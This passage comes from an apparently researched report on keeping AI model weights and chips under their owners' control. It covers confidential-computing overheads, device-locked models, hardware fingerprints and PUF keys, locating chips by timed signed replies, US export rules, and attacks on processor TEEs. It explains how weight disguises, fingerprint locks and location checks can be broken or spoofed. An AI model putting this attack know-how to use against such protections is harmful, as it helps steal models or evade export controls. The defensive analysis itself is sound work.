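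Other companies have reported larger losses on the same generation of chips. Yin and Wang (2026), of the confidential computing company Phala, measured losses of 13 to 27% on B300 and RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, even though matrix multiplication on the B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Tinfoil (2026), which sells private AI inference, found that the time between tokens rose by about 1% with software adapted to confidential computing and about 30% without it. The time between tokens could more than double when there were few simultaneous requests.

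Software differences probably explain much of this disagreement, since NVIDIA tested with recent changes to the serving software. An operator who loses 5% of throughput needs about 105 GPUs to do the work of 100. An operator who loses 39% needs about 164, and that difference could easily affect whether the owner insists on protection. Customers should therefore test their own model with the software they plan to use.

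Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich provide the main academic comparison, though on older chips. Inference without a GPU may suit small models, and they found it can sometimes be cheaper than using a protected H100. But when they spread a model over two processors, the performance lost to TDX rose to between 12 and 24%, partly because the link between the processors also needs encryption. In that setup, a model with 70 billion parameters generated text more slowly than a person reads.

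Protection slows training more than inference, because the GPUs exchange more data during training. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10 to 13% for the training settings they recommend, and Tinfoil reports that training throughput falls by 18 to 32%. An owner who wants the weights to stay unreadable from the start of training would have to accept slower training.

None of the GPU results in the table covers a model spread over several servers. In confidential computing mode, a GPU cannot send data directly to a GPU in another server, so the data must go through both servers' processors. Asad and Grunseid expect this to make large installations harder to run but did not measure the effect. Rubin reduces the problem by connecting 72 GPUs inside one protected system.

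### Services that hide prompts and services that hide weights

Some services use this technology to hide users' prompts from the company that provides the model, while others use it to hide the model's weights from whoever operates the machine.

| Service | What it mainly hides | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Prompts and answers | Cohere and the cloud operator |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users' requests | Apple and any outside host |
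| SpaceXAI models on Dell servers | Weights | The customer who runs the servers |
| Corvex Secure Model Weights | Weights | Corvex, which runs the servers |

In September 2026, Cohere added encryption to Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate installation. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak data. Until then, outsiders cannot fully inspect that software. Hiding prompts from the provider also makes abuse harder to notice.

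Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that need a larger model than the user's Apple device can run. NVIDIA says its GPUs will support the service, and Find AI List's *NVIDIA Confidential Computing to Help Expand Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* reports that the service is expanding from Apple's data centres to Google Cloud. Apple would then also have a reason to hide its model from Google.

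The arrangement between Dell and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, is closer to the problem of controlling where a model runs. According to NVIDIA, the companies use Blackwell GPUs to protect the model's weights and the customer's data on the customer's premises. NVIDIA describes the arrangement only briefly, without saying how many customers use it or what happens if one of them opens a server. In 2025, NVIDIA and Google Cloud announced a similar arrangement for Google's Gemini models.

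NVIDIA says that customers who accept a locked model on their own machines get privacy, depend less on services that charge for each use, and have more predictable costs when they use a model heavily.

A newer option, Confidential Bare Metal, is for developers that want to rent machines without trusting the cloud company. NVIDIA introduced it on 21 October 2026, according to the Chinese news site Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer rents a whole physical server and controls all its software, while hardware isolation and attestation prevent the cloud company from accessing the model. This suits a developer of advanced models better than a design in which the operator manages the server's main operating system.

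Cohere is the only model developer the Sina article names as a future user. Google Cloud is extending support to servers with NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 system. According to ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin*, a Russian trade report, Google is also making confidential virtual machines with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs generally available. CoreWeave plans to start with selected physical servers and later add Kubernetes.

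## Tying a model to one device or one kind of chip

A phone, a car or a small server in a shop may have to run a model without a network connection, and its owner can take it apart. Daily leases suit such devices badly because a car that was out of range for a week would lose access to its model. Developers have therefore looked for ways to tie a model to one device, so that the file is useless on any other.

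### A key for each device

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a separate licence for each device. A device passes attestation once, when the customer registers it, and receives a licence containing the model's key, encrypted so that only that device's secure hardware can read it. The device can then unlock the model offline. Someone who copies both the encrypted weights and the licence to a second device still can't decrypt the model there, because the second device has a different private key.

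Vinjam and Narukulla's design protects the decryption key better than it protects the weights. It accepts a TPM as the secure hardware, and a TPM can guard a key but is far too small to run a language model. The design loads the decrypted weights into the inference program. Unless that program also runs in a TEE, anyone who controls the device's operating system can copy the weights from the program's memory.

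Giving each device its own key also doesn't contain a leak. If a company sells a million phones with the same AI model on them, an attacker needs to extract the weights from only one, and can buy several to practise on. The attacker can also pick the phone with the weakest hardware, such as one with a flaw in its permanent boot code.

### Protecting part of the model

Running the whole model inside the TEE would keep the decrypted weights out of ordinary memory, but few devices have room for it. Arm TrustZone, the usual TEE in phones, offers only 10 to 32 megabytes of secure memory, according to *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, at least 125 times as much. A program can move the model through secure memory piece by piece, but in the paper's tests each token then took nearly six times as long with 4-bit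 weights and more than seven times as long with 8-bit weights.

Designers therefore often leave most of the weights outside the TEE, where the device's ordinary GPU can do the heavy multiplication. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) assumes that the device's owner can see everything in that GPU's memory. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) recounts that early designs such as DarkneTZ kept some layers in the TEE and left the rest undisguised. An attacker can copy the exposed layers and train replacements for the hidden ones, which should take much less work than training a whole model.

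Later designs disguise the exposed weights. Suppose a layer has the weights 2, 5 and 7, and the TEE multiplies them by the secret number 3 before giving them to the GPU. For the inputs 1, 3 and 4, the GPU calculates 6 × 1 + 15 × 3 + 21 × 4 = 135, and the TEE divides by 3 to get the correct result, 45. The attacker sees only 6, 15 and 21, but these are in the same proportions as the original weights, so much of what the layer has learned is still visible.

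Real schemes use stronger disguises. ShadowNet shuffles the parts of a layer and multiplies each by a different random number. NNSplitter alters about 0.002% of the weights and keeps the correct values in the TEE. For a model with 8 billion weights, that would be about 160,000 values. ArrowCloak combines shuffling and multiplication with a mask, a large grid of numbers that it adds to the weights.

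The TEE has to undo the disguise with far less work than the multiplication itself, or using the GPU would be pointless. This favours disguises with a simple structure, which an attacker can look for. ArrowCloak generates its mask from a few short lists of numbers, and *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* reports breaking the scheme through that regularity. Other systems add random noise to the data they send to the GPU, and *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in those that prepare the noise in advance.

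Some designers aim for less than full secrecy. *LoREnc* (2026) encrypts part of a model and keeps the keys in secure hardware. The method is designed to resist known ways of restoring the missing weights, including limited retraining, but there is no mathematical proof that restoration is impossible. Its threat model also excludes leaked keys and physical side channels, which both matter when the attacker owns the phone.

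### Soft locks

Another approach is to try to make leaked weights work badly, or not at all, on the wrong hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) calls this a soft lock if the model becomes slow or inaccurate, and a hard lock if it stops working.

Their soft locks exploit differences between chips. Some chips run a model faster after pruning, which sets many of its weights to zero. Chips also differ in which number formats they handle quickly. Of the ten AI chips that Clifford and colleagues compared, only two supported 4-bit integers. A soft lock trains the model to do well in a setting that suits the approved chip and badly in one that suits other chips, by minimising

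E(approved) + λ(ε − E(forbidden))²

where E is the model's error in each setting, ε is the error the owner wants in the forbidden setting and λ sets how much that goal counts. The tests used ε = 5 and λ = 1. If the model's error in the forbidden setting is 0.2, the second term is (5 − 0.2)² = 23.04. Training reduces this term by making the model worse in that setting, until the error reaches 5.

The locks worked well on small models. ResNet18, which sorts pictures into ten categories, kept 93% accuracy in the approved setting and fell to 10%, no better than guessing, when pruned by half. For the larger ResNet50, a lock between a 16-bit and an 8-bit format cut accuracy from 91% to 10%. But a lock between two 8-bit formats failed, reducing ResNet50's accuracy to 50% in the approved format and 43% in the forbidden one.

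Clifford and colleagues also tried to remove their locks.

- A chip can imitate the approved setting in software. For OPT-2.7B, a small language model, this roughly halved the speed.
- An attacker with suitable training data can retrain the model. This restored most of the accuracy within about five passes through the data when the lock targeted 50% pruning, but it did not fully repair models with locks at 5% or 25%.
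- An attacker can add random noise to the weights, which is much cheaper than retraining. It recovered much of the accuracy in some cases and almost none in others.

Halving a stolen model's speed does little to deter theft, because even at twice the price, inference costs a thief far less than training a model would.

### Hard locks

A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key that the approved chip can recreate from its own behaviour. Clifford and colleagues call that behaviour a fingerprint and propose three kinds, based on the chip's clock, rounding and memory. They measured the first two on real GPUs but took the figures for the third from earlier research.

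| Fingerprint | How the program obtains it | What it identifies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Counts the clock cycles that a series of additions takes | A family of chips | At most 20 bits |
| Rounding | Hashes the tiny errors in a series of calculations | A GPU model and software version | Varies |
| Memory | Reads the pattern in on-chip memory at power-on | One chip, or a wider group if the owner prefers | Over 256 bits |

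ResNet18 kept its full accuracy of 95.4% with the right fingerprint and fell to 10% with a wrong one. Unscrambling took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time, which the user would notice only when the model loads.

The clock fingerprint is easy to break. It has 20 bits, or 1,048,576 possible values, and trying them all on ResNet18 would take one processor between four and 33 days, or less if the attacker divided the work among several machines. Each guess can require more computation with a larger model. If the scrambling method makes every wrong key produce plausible-looking weights, the attacker has to run the model to test each guess.

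An attacker who steals an AI model locked to a common GPU may not need to guess the fingerprint, because they could rent the same kind of GPU and measure it. The RTX 2080 Ti and RTX 8000 gave the same clock fingerprint because they contain the same kind of chip. The rounding fingerprint was also identical on different GPUs of the same model running the same software version.

Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that none of their locks provides security on its own, and they assume that the attacker does not have the approved hardware. That assumption may hold when a thief copies a model file from a server, but it fails when the model is on a phone, because anyone can buy the phone.

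Later work moves more of the locking mechanism into secure hardware. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) trains a model to work only when each input carries a trigger derived from the device. Its version of ResNet18 was 94.13% accurate with the trigger and 6.02% without. If the trigger is always the same, an attacker who intercepts one input can reuse its trigger on other devices. *LLA* (2025) locks generative models with a small module in the AI chip and assumes that the attacker may have all the weights. The secret never has to leave the chip, but a chip maker has to build in the module.

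According to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), earlier locks weaken when an owner fine-tunes the model after delivery, because the training changes the locked weights. The paper's method, ADALOC, lets fine-tuning change only a small set of weights that stays in the TEE.

### Keys from physical differences

The memory fingerprint is an example of a physical unclonable function, or PUF. No two manufactured chips are exactly alike, even if they share a design. Their transistors switch at slightly different voltages, and signals cross them at slightly different speeds. A PUF turns these differences into a number. When on-chip memory receives power, for example, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells settle the same way every time. A few do not, so the device needs error-correction data to get the same key at each start.

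*Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) explains that a physically unclonable function lets a chip create its key only when needed instead of storing it in fuses or memory, so an attacker who opens the chip while it is switched off finds no stored key. But the key and the decrypted weights still exist while the device is using them.

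A long key also doesn't make the rest of the design secure. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) reports an attack on a scheme that scrambles a network's weights with a 256-bit PUF key, which is too long to find by trying every possibility.

### Checking which model a device runs

AttestLLM addresses the opposite problem, where a company has tuned a phone for one approved model and wants to stop a reseller from replacing it. Zhang and colleagues hide a watermark, a secret string of bits specific to the device, in the approved model's weights. They adjust each layer slightly until its response to certain secret inputs, multiplied by a secret matrix, gives that layer's part of the string. Layers carry 20 bits on average, but those with stronger peak responses carry fewer, to protect the quality of the model's answers.

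While the phone generates an answer, the TEE runs a check every 100 tokens. It picks a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory, gives them the secret inputs and reads the bits. If any bit is wrong, the device resets.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters. Every layer of the watermarked models passed the checks, and no layer of the unmarked models did. On an eight-core Arm processor, the checks added 8 to 9% to the time per token and about 7% to the energy. Accuracy on standard language tests fell by less than 0.2% on average. The TEE on the test device had 512 megabytes of memory, which required extra software because TrustZone alone provides much less.

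An attacker who changes only a few layers may be lucky. If a model has *n* layers, the attacker changes *t* of them and each check covers *k*, the chance of escaping *r* checks is

P = [C(*n* − *t*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)]ʳ

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The model Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and each check covers four. An attacker who changes four layers has a 61% chance of passing one check but only a 0.7% chance of passing the ten checks in a 1,000-token conversation. By the same formula, an attacker who changes one layer escapes all ten 31% of the time.

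In one test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, and those four failed the check. When they fine-tuned the whole model, every layer failed. They also argue, without measurements, that the check resists two other attacks. They expect that an attacker cannot forge the watermark without the secret inputs and matrix, or run one model while showing the TEE another, because software beneath the operating system tracks the memory that holds the model. The second argument assumes that the operating system is trustworthy, so the check depends on secure boot.

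AttestLLM controls which model runs on a device, but it doesn't prevent that model from running elsewhere. Its watermark barely affects the model's answers, so a copy of the weights works normally on a laptop that doesn't check for the watermark.

### A model built into the chip

Taalas, a start-up founded in Toronto in 2023, makes the weights part of the chip. Its first product, the HC1, contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. According to aicentral's *Hardwired*, the factory fixes the weights permanently in read-only memory, while ordinary on-chip memory holds the current conversation and small adapters. Taalas developed the chip for speed and low cost. Its chief executive, Bajic, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, although storing the weights in 3 and 6 bits somewhat reduces answer quality. He told The Next Platform (2026) that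 the next generation could hold 20 billion parameters per chip. A model with a trillion parameters would then need 50 chips.

AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026 and plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs. The price could reach $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion is conditional, according to the Russian trade report *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026).

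A device with such a chip has no file of weights to copy. An attacker would probably have to take the chip apart and read its transistors under a microscope, as people have done with the read-only memory of much older and simpler chips. But the chip works for whoever has it, in any country, and the model's owner has no key to withhold. The owner also has to trust the chip's designer and factory with the weights. Taalas avoided that problem with its first product by choosing a model that anyone can download.

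### Updates, repair and resale

A vendor can update an encrypted model much like other software. Vinjam and Narukulla estimate that a minor update changes 2 to 5% of the weights, so sending only the changes would reduce the download by 95 to 98%. Repairs are harder to handle, because replacing the chip that holds the key means the customer needs a new licence, and a vendor that has gone out of business cannot issue one. A physical unclonable function (PUF) has the same drawback, since nobody can transfer the old chip's physical differences to a new one. When the owner sells the device, the licence goes with it, so the seller can't move the model to a new device.

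A fingerprint lock can also fail on a device that has not been repaired, because a software update may change the rounding fingerprint or an ageing chip may behave differently. Clifford and colleagues suggest tolerating small differences, but this makes the lock easier to open by guessing. With AttestLLM, the vendor has to watermark every new version, and a second-hand buyer of the device cannot fine-tune or replace the model.

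A Taalas chip is easy to repair or resell, because a replacement card needs no licence. But the owner can change the model only slightly, with adapters, and a new model requires a new chip, which Taalas says it can produce in two months. In *AI baked into silicon*, falkai points out that people who buy a wearable device with such a chip will be stuck with its original model. That would be a particular problem if someone found a dangerous flaw in the model that adapters could not fix.

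### What an attacker needs to move the model

Several of these methods fail once the attacker has the approved device or another chip of the same kind.

| Method | What the attacker needs to run the model elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Per-device key, weights decrypted into ordinary memory | One device and control of its operating system |
| Per-device key, whole model inside the TEE | One device and a way to break its TEE |
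| Partial protection | The exposed weights and a way to undo the disguise or retrain the missing part |
| Soft lock | The locked file, plus extra computing power or training data |
| Hard lock with a clock or rounding fingerprint | The locked file and brief access to a matching chip and software |
| Encryption with a PUF key | The approved chip and a way to read the key or weights while it runs |
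| AttestLLM watermark alone | A copy of the weights |
| Model built into silicon | The chip itself |

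## From an approved machine to an approved country

An approved chip running approved software passes attestation in any country. Intel's combined attestation, for example, covers a confidential virtual machine and its GPUs but not their location.

Two familiar kinds of evidence about location, GPS signals and internet addresses, are easy to falsify. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls, and that people can fake them. An internet address shows only where a connection appears to come from. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 NVIDIA GPUs behind addresses that databases place in China, including 32 tightly restricted B300s. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), Lava cautioned that the hardware could be elsewhere,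 with a proxy routing its traffic through China. A server in China could just as easily use a proxy in Malaysia to appear to be there.

### Timing a signed reply

A better method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a new random number, like the nonce in attestation. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and records the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

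The time limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ v × t / 2

where d is the distance, v is the speed of the signal and t is the time for the round trip. Signals in glass fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second, and light in empty space at about 300,000.

| Round trip | Greatest distance at fibre speed | Greatest distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
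| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | 7,500 km |

Most internet traffic travels through fibre, but a verifier that expects cheating should assume signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, because a radio link can be faster than fibre.

The chip also has to sign quickly. In the PAL\*M experiments, producing the signed reports took about a second. A one-second round trip would show only that the chip was within 150,000 km, more than three times the Earth's circumference. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but every 10 milliseconds of uncertainty in that time would add 1,500 km to the distance limit.

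*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a firmware update that gives each chip a secret key for this purpose and a small interface for responding to landmark servers. It estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million, and that 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer suggests that using existing cloud servers as landmarks could cost less.

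### How precise the method is

One landmark places the chip inside a circle, and a second narrows its location to the overlap of two circles. Suppose the landmarks are 1,200 km apart, and the chip answers the first in 10 milliseconds and the second in 5. At fibre speed, it is within 1,000 km of the first and 500 km of the second. On a flat map, the overlap is a lens 300 km wide and about 820 km long. A third landmark in another direction could shrink this area further.

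Congestion widens the area. If it delayed the second reply by 4 milliseconds, that circle would grow to 900 km and the lens would be 700 km wide. The landmark can reduce the problem by sending many challenges and using only the fastest reply. This is safe because no reply can arrive faster than the distance allows.

Some delay remains even on a quiet network. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites earlier measurements in which the edge of the network, where a machine connects to the wider internet, added about 5 milliseconds. At fibre speed, that corresponds to 500 km. The paper's own method uses three verifiers surrounding the place where a server is supposed to be. They time their messages to the server and to one another. The times between verifiers show how long messages currently take over known distances.

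Published accuracy figures come mostly from ordinary internet devices. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) reports locating devices to within 100 km across much of the area it tested, with better results when the servers used different internet providers and lay in different directions. A prototype exists for one AI chip, NVIDIA's H100, but Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary and give no error figure. It therefore shows that an H100 can answer the challenge, but not how accurately the chip can be located.

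Whether an error of 100 km matters depends on the place. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away. That rules out mainland China, since even Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore. But parts of Malaysia and Indonesia are well within 300 km, so you cannot tell from the reply which of the three countries the chip is in. Separating neighbouring countries requires landmarks very close to the chip, ideally in the same city or building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark this close can give very high precision.

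The same paper suggests a way to reveal less to the landmark. The chip would time the landmark's replies itself and sign only a statement that it is in a permitted area. That could appeal to a customer who accepts a restriction by country but doesn't want an American company to know which building holds its servers.

### Seeming farther away and seeming nearer

An operator can easily make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies. This doesn't help the operator if the chip has to prove that it is near an approved place, because a slow reply fails. But a regulator could not use reply times to prove that a chip was in a forbidden country, because the operator could always add enough delay that the chip might be in another country.

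Making a distant chip seem nearer is much harder. The operator could put a second machine beside the landmark to answer quickly, but that machine would need the chip's private key to sign the random number. The method therefore fails if someone extracts the key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that stronger physical protection of that key would make location checks much more trustworthy than on existing chips.

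Avellar and Grunewald warn that an operator could also use private fibre to shorten the delay, which would mislead a verifier that estimates distance from ordinary traffic. If replies normally take one millisecond for every 60 km, a verifier will place a chip that replies in 10 milliseconds 600 km away, even though the chip could be 1,000 km away on a straight private line. The strict formula avoids this mistake because private fibre cannot beat the speed of light, but it shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km. A verifier therefore has to choose between an estimate that a wealthy operator can distort and a limit that may include several countries.

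An attacker who controls a landmark can report false times. Using many landmarks helps. *BFT-PoLoc* remained more than 95% accurate under an attack that inflated distances, provided most of the servers were honest.

The method also cannot locate a chip during shipping, because a chip can respond only once someone has installed it and connected it to a network. This is a serious gap for export controls, since smugglers typically divert chips in transit. It matters much less to a model's owner, because an uninstalled chip cannot run the model.

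### NVIDIA's tracking tool

NVIDIA has built the method into an optional product and is now making it compulsory for some customers. Before the software's release, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that it would be available first on Blackwell chips. The software would use the GPU's confidential computing functions and estimate location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers.

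NVIDIA introduced the resulting service, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. The operator installs a small program on each server, which sends data such as temperature, errors and power use to NVIDIA's cloud service. According to NVIDIA, the program is open source and cannot change the server's settings. The service also uses attestation to check that each GPU is genuine and has the expected firmware, and reports a pass or a fail. It does this every day and whenever the operator asks. This check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper, so for an H100 the service must rely on data that the operator's own server supplies.

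Fleet Intelligence cannot switch a GPU off. *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* (Jacobs) concludes that the optional version would do little against smuggling, because a smuggler could choose not to install it.

In November 2026 NVIDIA began to close that gap. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia now reportedly have to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. The company went further on 30 November. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that NVIDIA will require some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they can show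 the US Commerce Department which chips they have and where. NVIDIA will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

In its announcement, NVIDIA disclosed no penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. NVIDIA also did not give a starting date or explain how the audits would establish a chip's location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

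Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. For comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a wide range for the smuggled chips, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, and its median estimate would amount to about a third of China's total computing power. That median is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's description of smuggling as "a nonfactor".

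### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties in the US Congress want to legally require location checks. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. In November, Congress was negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, with the final text expected in December.

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been diverted. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that Commerce could choose among several kinds of mechanism, including timed replies and periodic on-site inspections. Companies would also have to share credible information about diverted chips with the government, according to Asianet Newsable's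 *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a company could move the evidence beforehand. A recent case supports this worry. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China illegally and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the original serial numbers, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Non-working replicas could not have signed a cryptographic challenge.

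CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found timed replies more cost-effective than physical inspections and concluded that the best system would probably combine timed replies with a small number of inspections. Using both makes sense because they catch different kinds of cheating. An inspector can notice a chip that somebody has opened to extract its key, while a timed reply can expose an empty box labelled as a server.

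The chip industry has opposed the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the technology lobby group TechNet called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of their technical feasibility first. The bill then allowed only 180 days. The committee's version doubles that, and NVIDIA has since built a tracking system itself, which weakens the feasibility argument. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) separately objects that passing the measure within the defence bill inhibits debate about it.

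The other main objection concerns trust abroad. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over "serious security issues" with its H20 chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American experts had revealed the chips could report their location and shut down remotely. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no kill switches or back doors. The company worries that customers who distrust tracked chips will buy from competitors such as Huawei.

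Timed replies need neither a kill switch nor access to a customer's data. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids back doors like the one in the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that would have let US law enforcement read encrypted messages. But a foreign customer cannot easily confirm what closed firmware does, and a company that can install an update for location checks could install a different one later. The distrust is therefore reasonable even if the accusation about the H20 is wrong.

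### Locating the model

Verifying a chip's location does not show which model it runs. A GPU that responds promptly from an approved data centre may be running an approved model, a stolen one or nothing. A copy of the approved model may also be running on another chip whose location nobody has verified.

To confine a model to a country, its owner has to make location a condition for releasing the key. The acceptance rule for a server with one processor and eight GPUs would become

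Release = Accept ∧ Near(CPU) ∧ Near(GPU 0) ∧ … ∧ Near(GPU 7)

where Accept is the result of ordinary attestation and Near is true if that chip has signed a new challenge fast enough to be in the permitted area. The processor needs the check too, because it also handles readable weights.

The proof of location also has to come from the same chips as the attestation reports. Suppose an operator has one server in Malaysia and another in Shanghai, and the model's owner permits only Malaysia. The Shanghai server sends genuine attestation reports, while the Malaysian server answers the landmark. If the key-release service checks the reports and the location replies separately, it encrypts the model's key for the Shanghai server. The service can prevent this by accepting a location reply only if the attestation report covers the key that signed the reply.

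Under this rule, the operator would gain little by moving the server afterwards. Moving a server normally means unplugging it, so it has to request the key again, and in another country it fails the location check. A lease can add further checks while the server is running. But the rule could also cut off honest customers, because a faulty landmark or a slow network could make a correctly located server fail the check.

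The 12 steps of NVIDIA's reference architecture do not include a location check. Fleet Intelligence displays its results to the operator, and NVIDIA's introduction to it does not describe any connection to a key-release service. An owner who wanted the combined check would have to build it or ask the supplier to add it.

US export rules once gave owners a legal reason to prove which country their chips were in. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, controlled exports of chips and the weights of certain advanced models. One of its authorisations for data centres required applicants to show that chips had not left the intended country, and according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, it named timed replies as a way to do so. The government never enforced the rule. The Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November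 2026, removing both the control on weights and the special authorisation for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Once a model is public, its weights may show what kind of chip trained it. Training starts from random numbers, and common software generates them in a pattern that depends on how many processing units the chip has. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* reports that the research group UnemploymentLabs matched the weights of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4, to the pattern of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The method cannot show where those chips were, so the developers might have smuggled them into China or rented them in another country.

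### Users in other countries

A user does not have to be near a model to use it. Someone in Beijing can send prompts to a server in Malaysia, and the server will pass every test of its hardware, software and location. It will also pass if a company in another country rents the chips and runs its own model on them.

Chinese companies rent computing power abroad on a large scale. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* estimated in October 2026 that they could access the equivalent of almost a million H100s in data centres in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that such rentals supply two fifths of China's computing power for AI. Even knowing every chip's exact location would not reduce that share, because the rented chips are where their owners say they are.

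The Commerce Department has therefore begun to regulate access as well as location. In January 2026 it eased exports of chips up to the level of NVIDIA's H200 to China, but required exporters to identify their customers' remote users in certain countries, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's maximum speed. The Vanguard USA's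 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between two buildings.

The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting enough of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence even though no chip has moved. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one. Exporters have to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and a data centre's refusal to supply this information counts as a warning sign. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

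The department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and NVIDIA supports a law that would give the rule explicit authority. One weakness is that the rule doesn't apply inside the United States. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that Chinese companies will turn to northern Virginia for computing power they can no longer rent in Malaysia.

To apply this rule, someone has to examine company records, because an attestation report doesn't show who owns the customer. A chip can sign a statement about its firmware, and a landmark can time the chip's reply, but neither shows that a Singaporean customer belongs to a company in Shanghai. The customer may also have hidden its owner behind several other firms.

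The 750-chip threshold also leaves out small users. A person who sends a few hundred prompts a day to a model abroad uses a tiny fraction of one chip. To exclude people in a certain country, the model's owner has to rely on account details, payment records and internet addresses, and a proxy can disguise the address.

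## How the protected environment has been broken

Attestation, key release and location checks all depend on a processor keeping its secrets. Since October 2025, researchers have shown several times that Intel and AMD server processors can fail to do this. Some attacks need equipment attached to the machine's memory, and others need only control of its software. Many of them let an attacker forge the attestation reports that are used to decide whether to release a locked model.

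### What encrypted memory reveals

A confidential virtual machine keeps most of its data in memory modules that plug into the motherboard. The processor encrypts the data before it leaves the chip, so someone who taps the connection sees only ciphertext. The usual tool for tapping it is an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks, current TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. The ciphertext depends only on the data, its address and a fixed key, so identical data at the same address always produces identical ciphertext.

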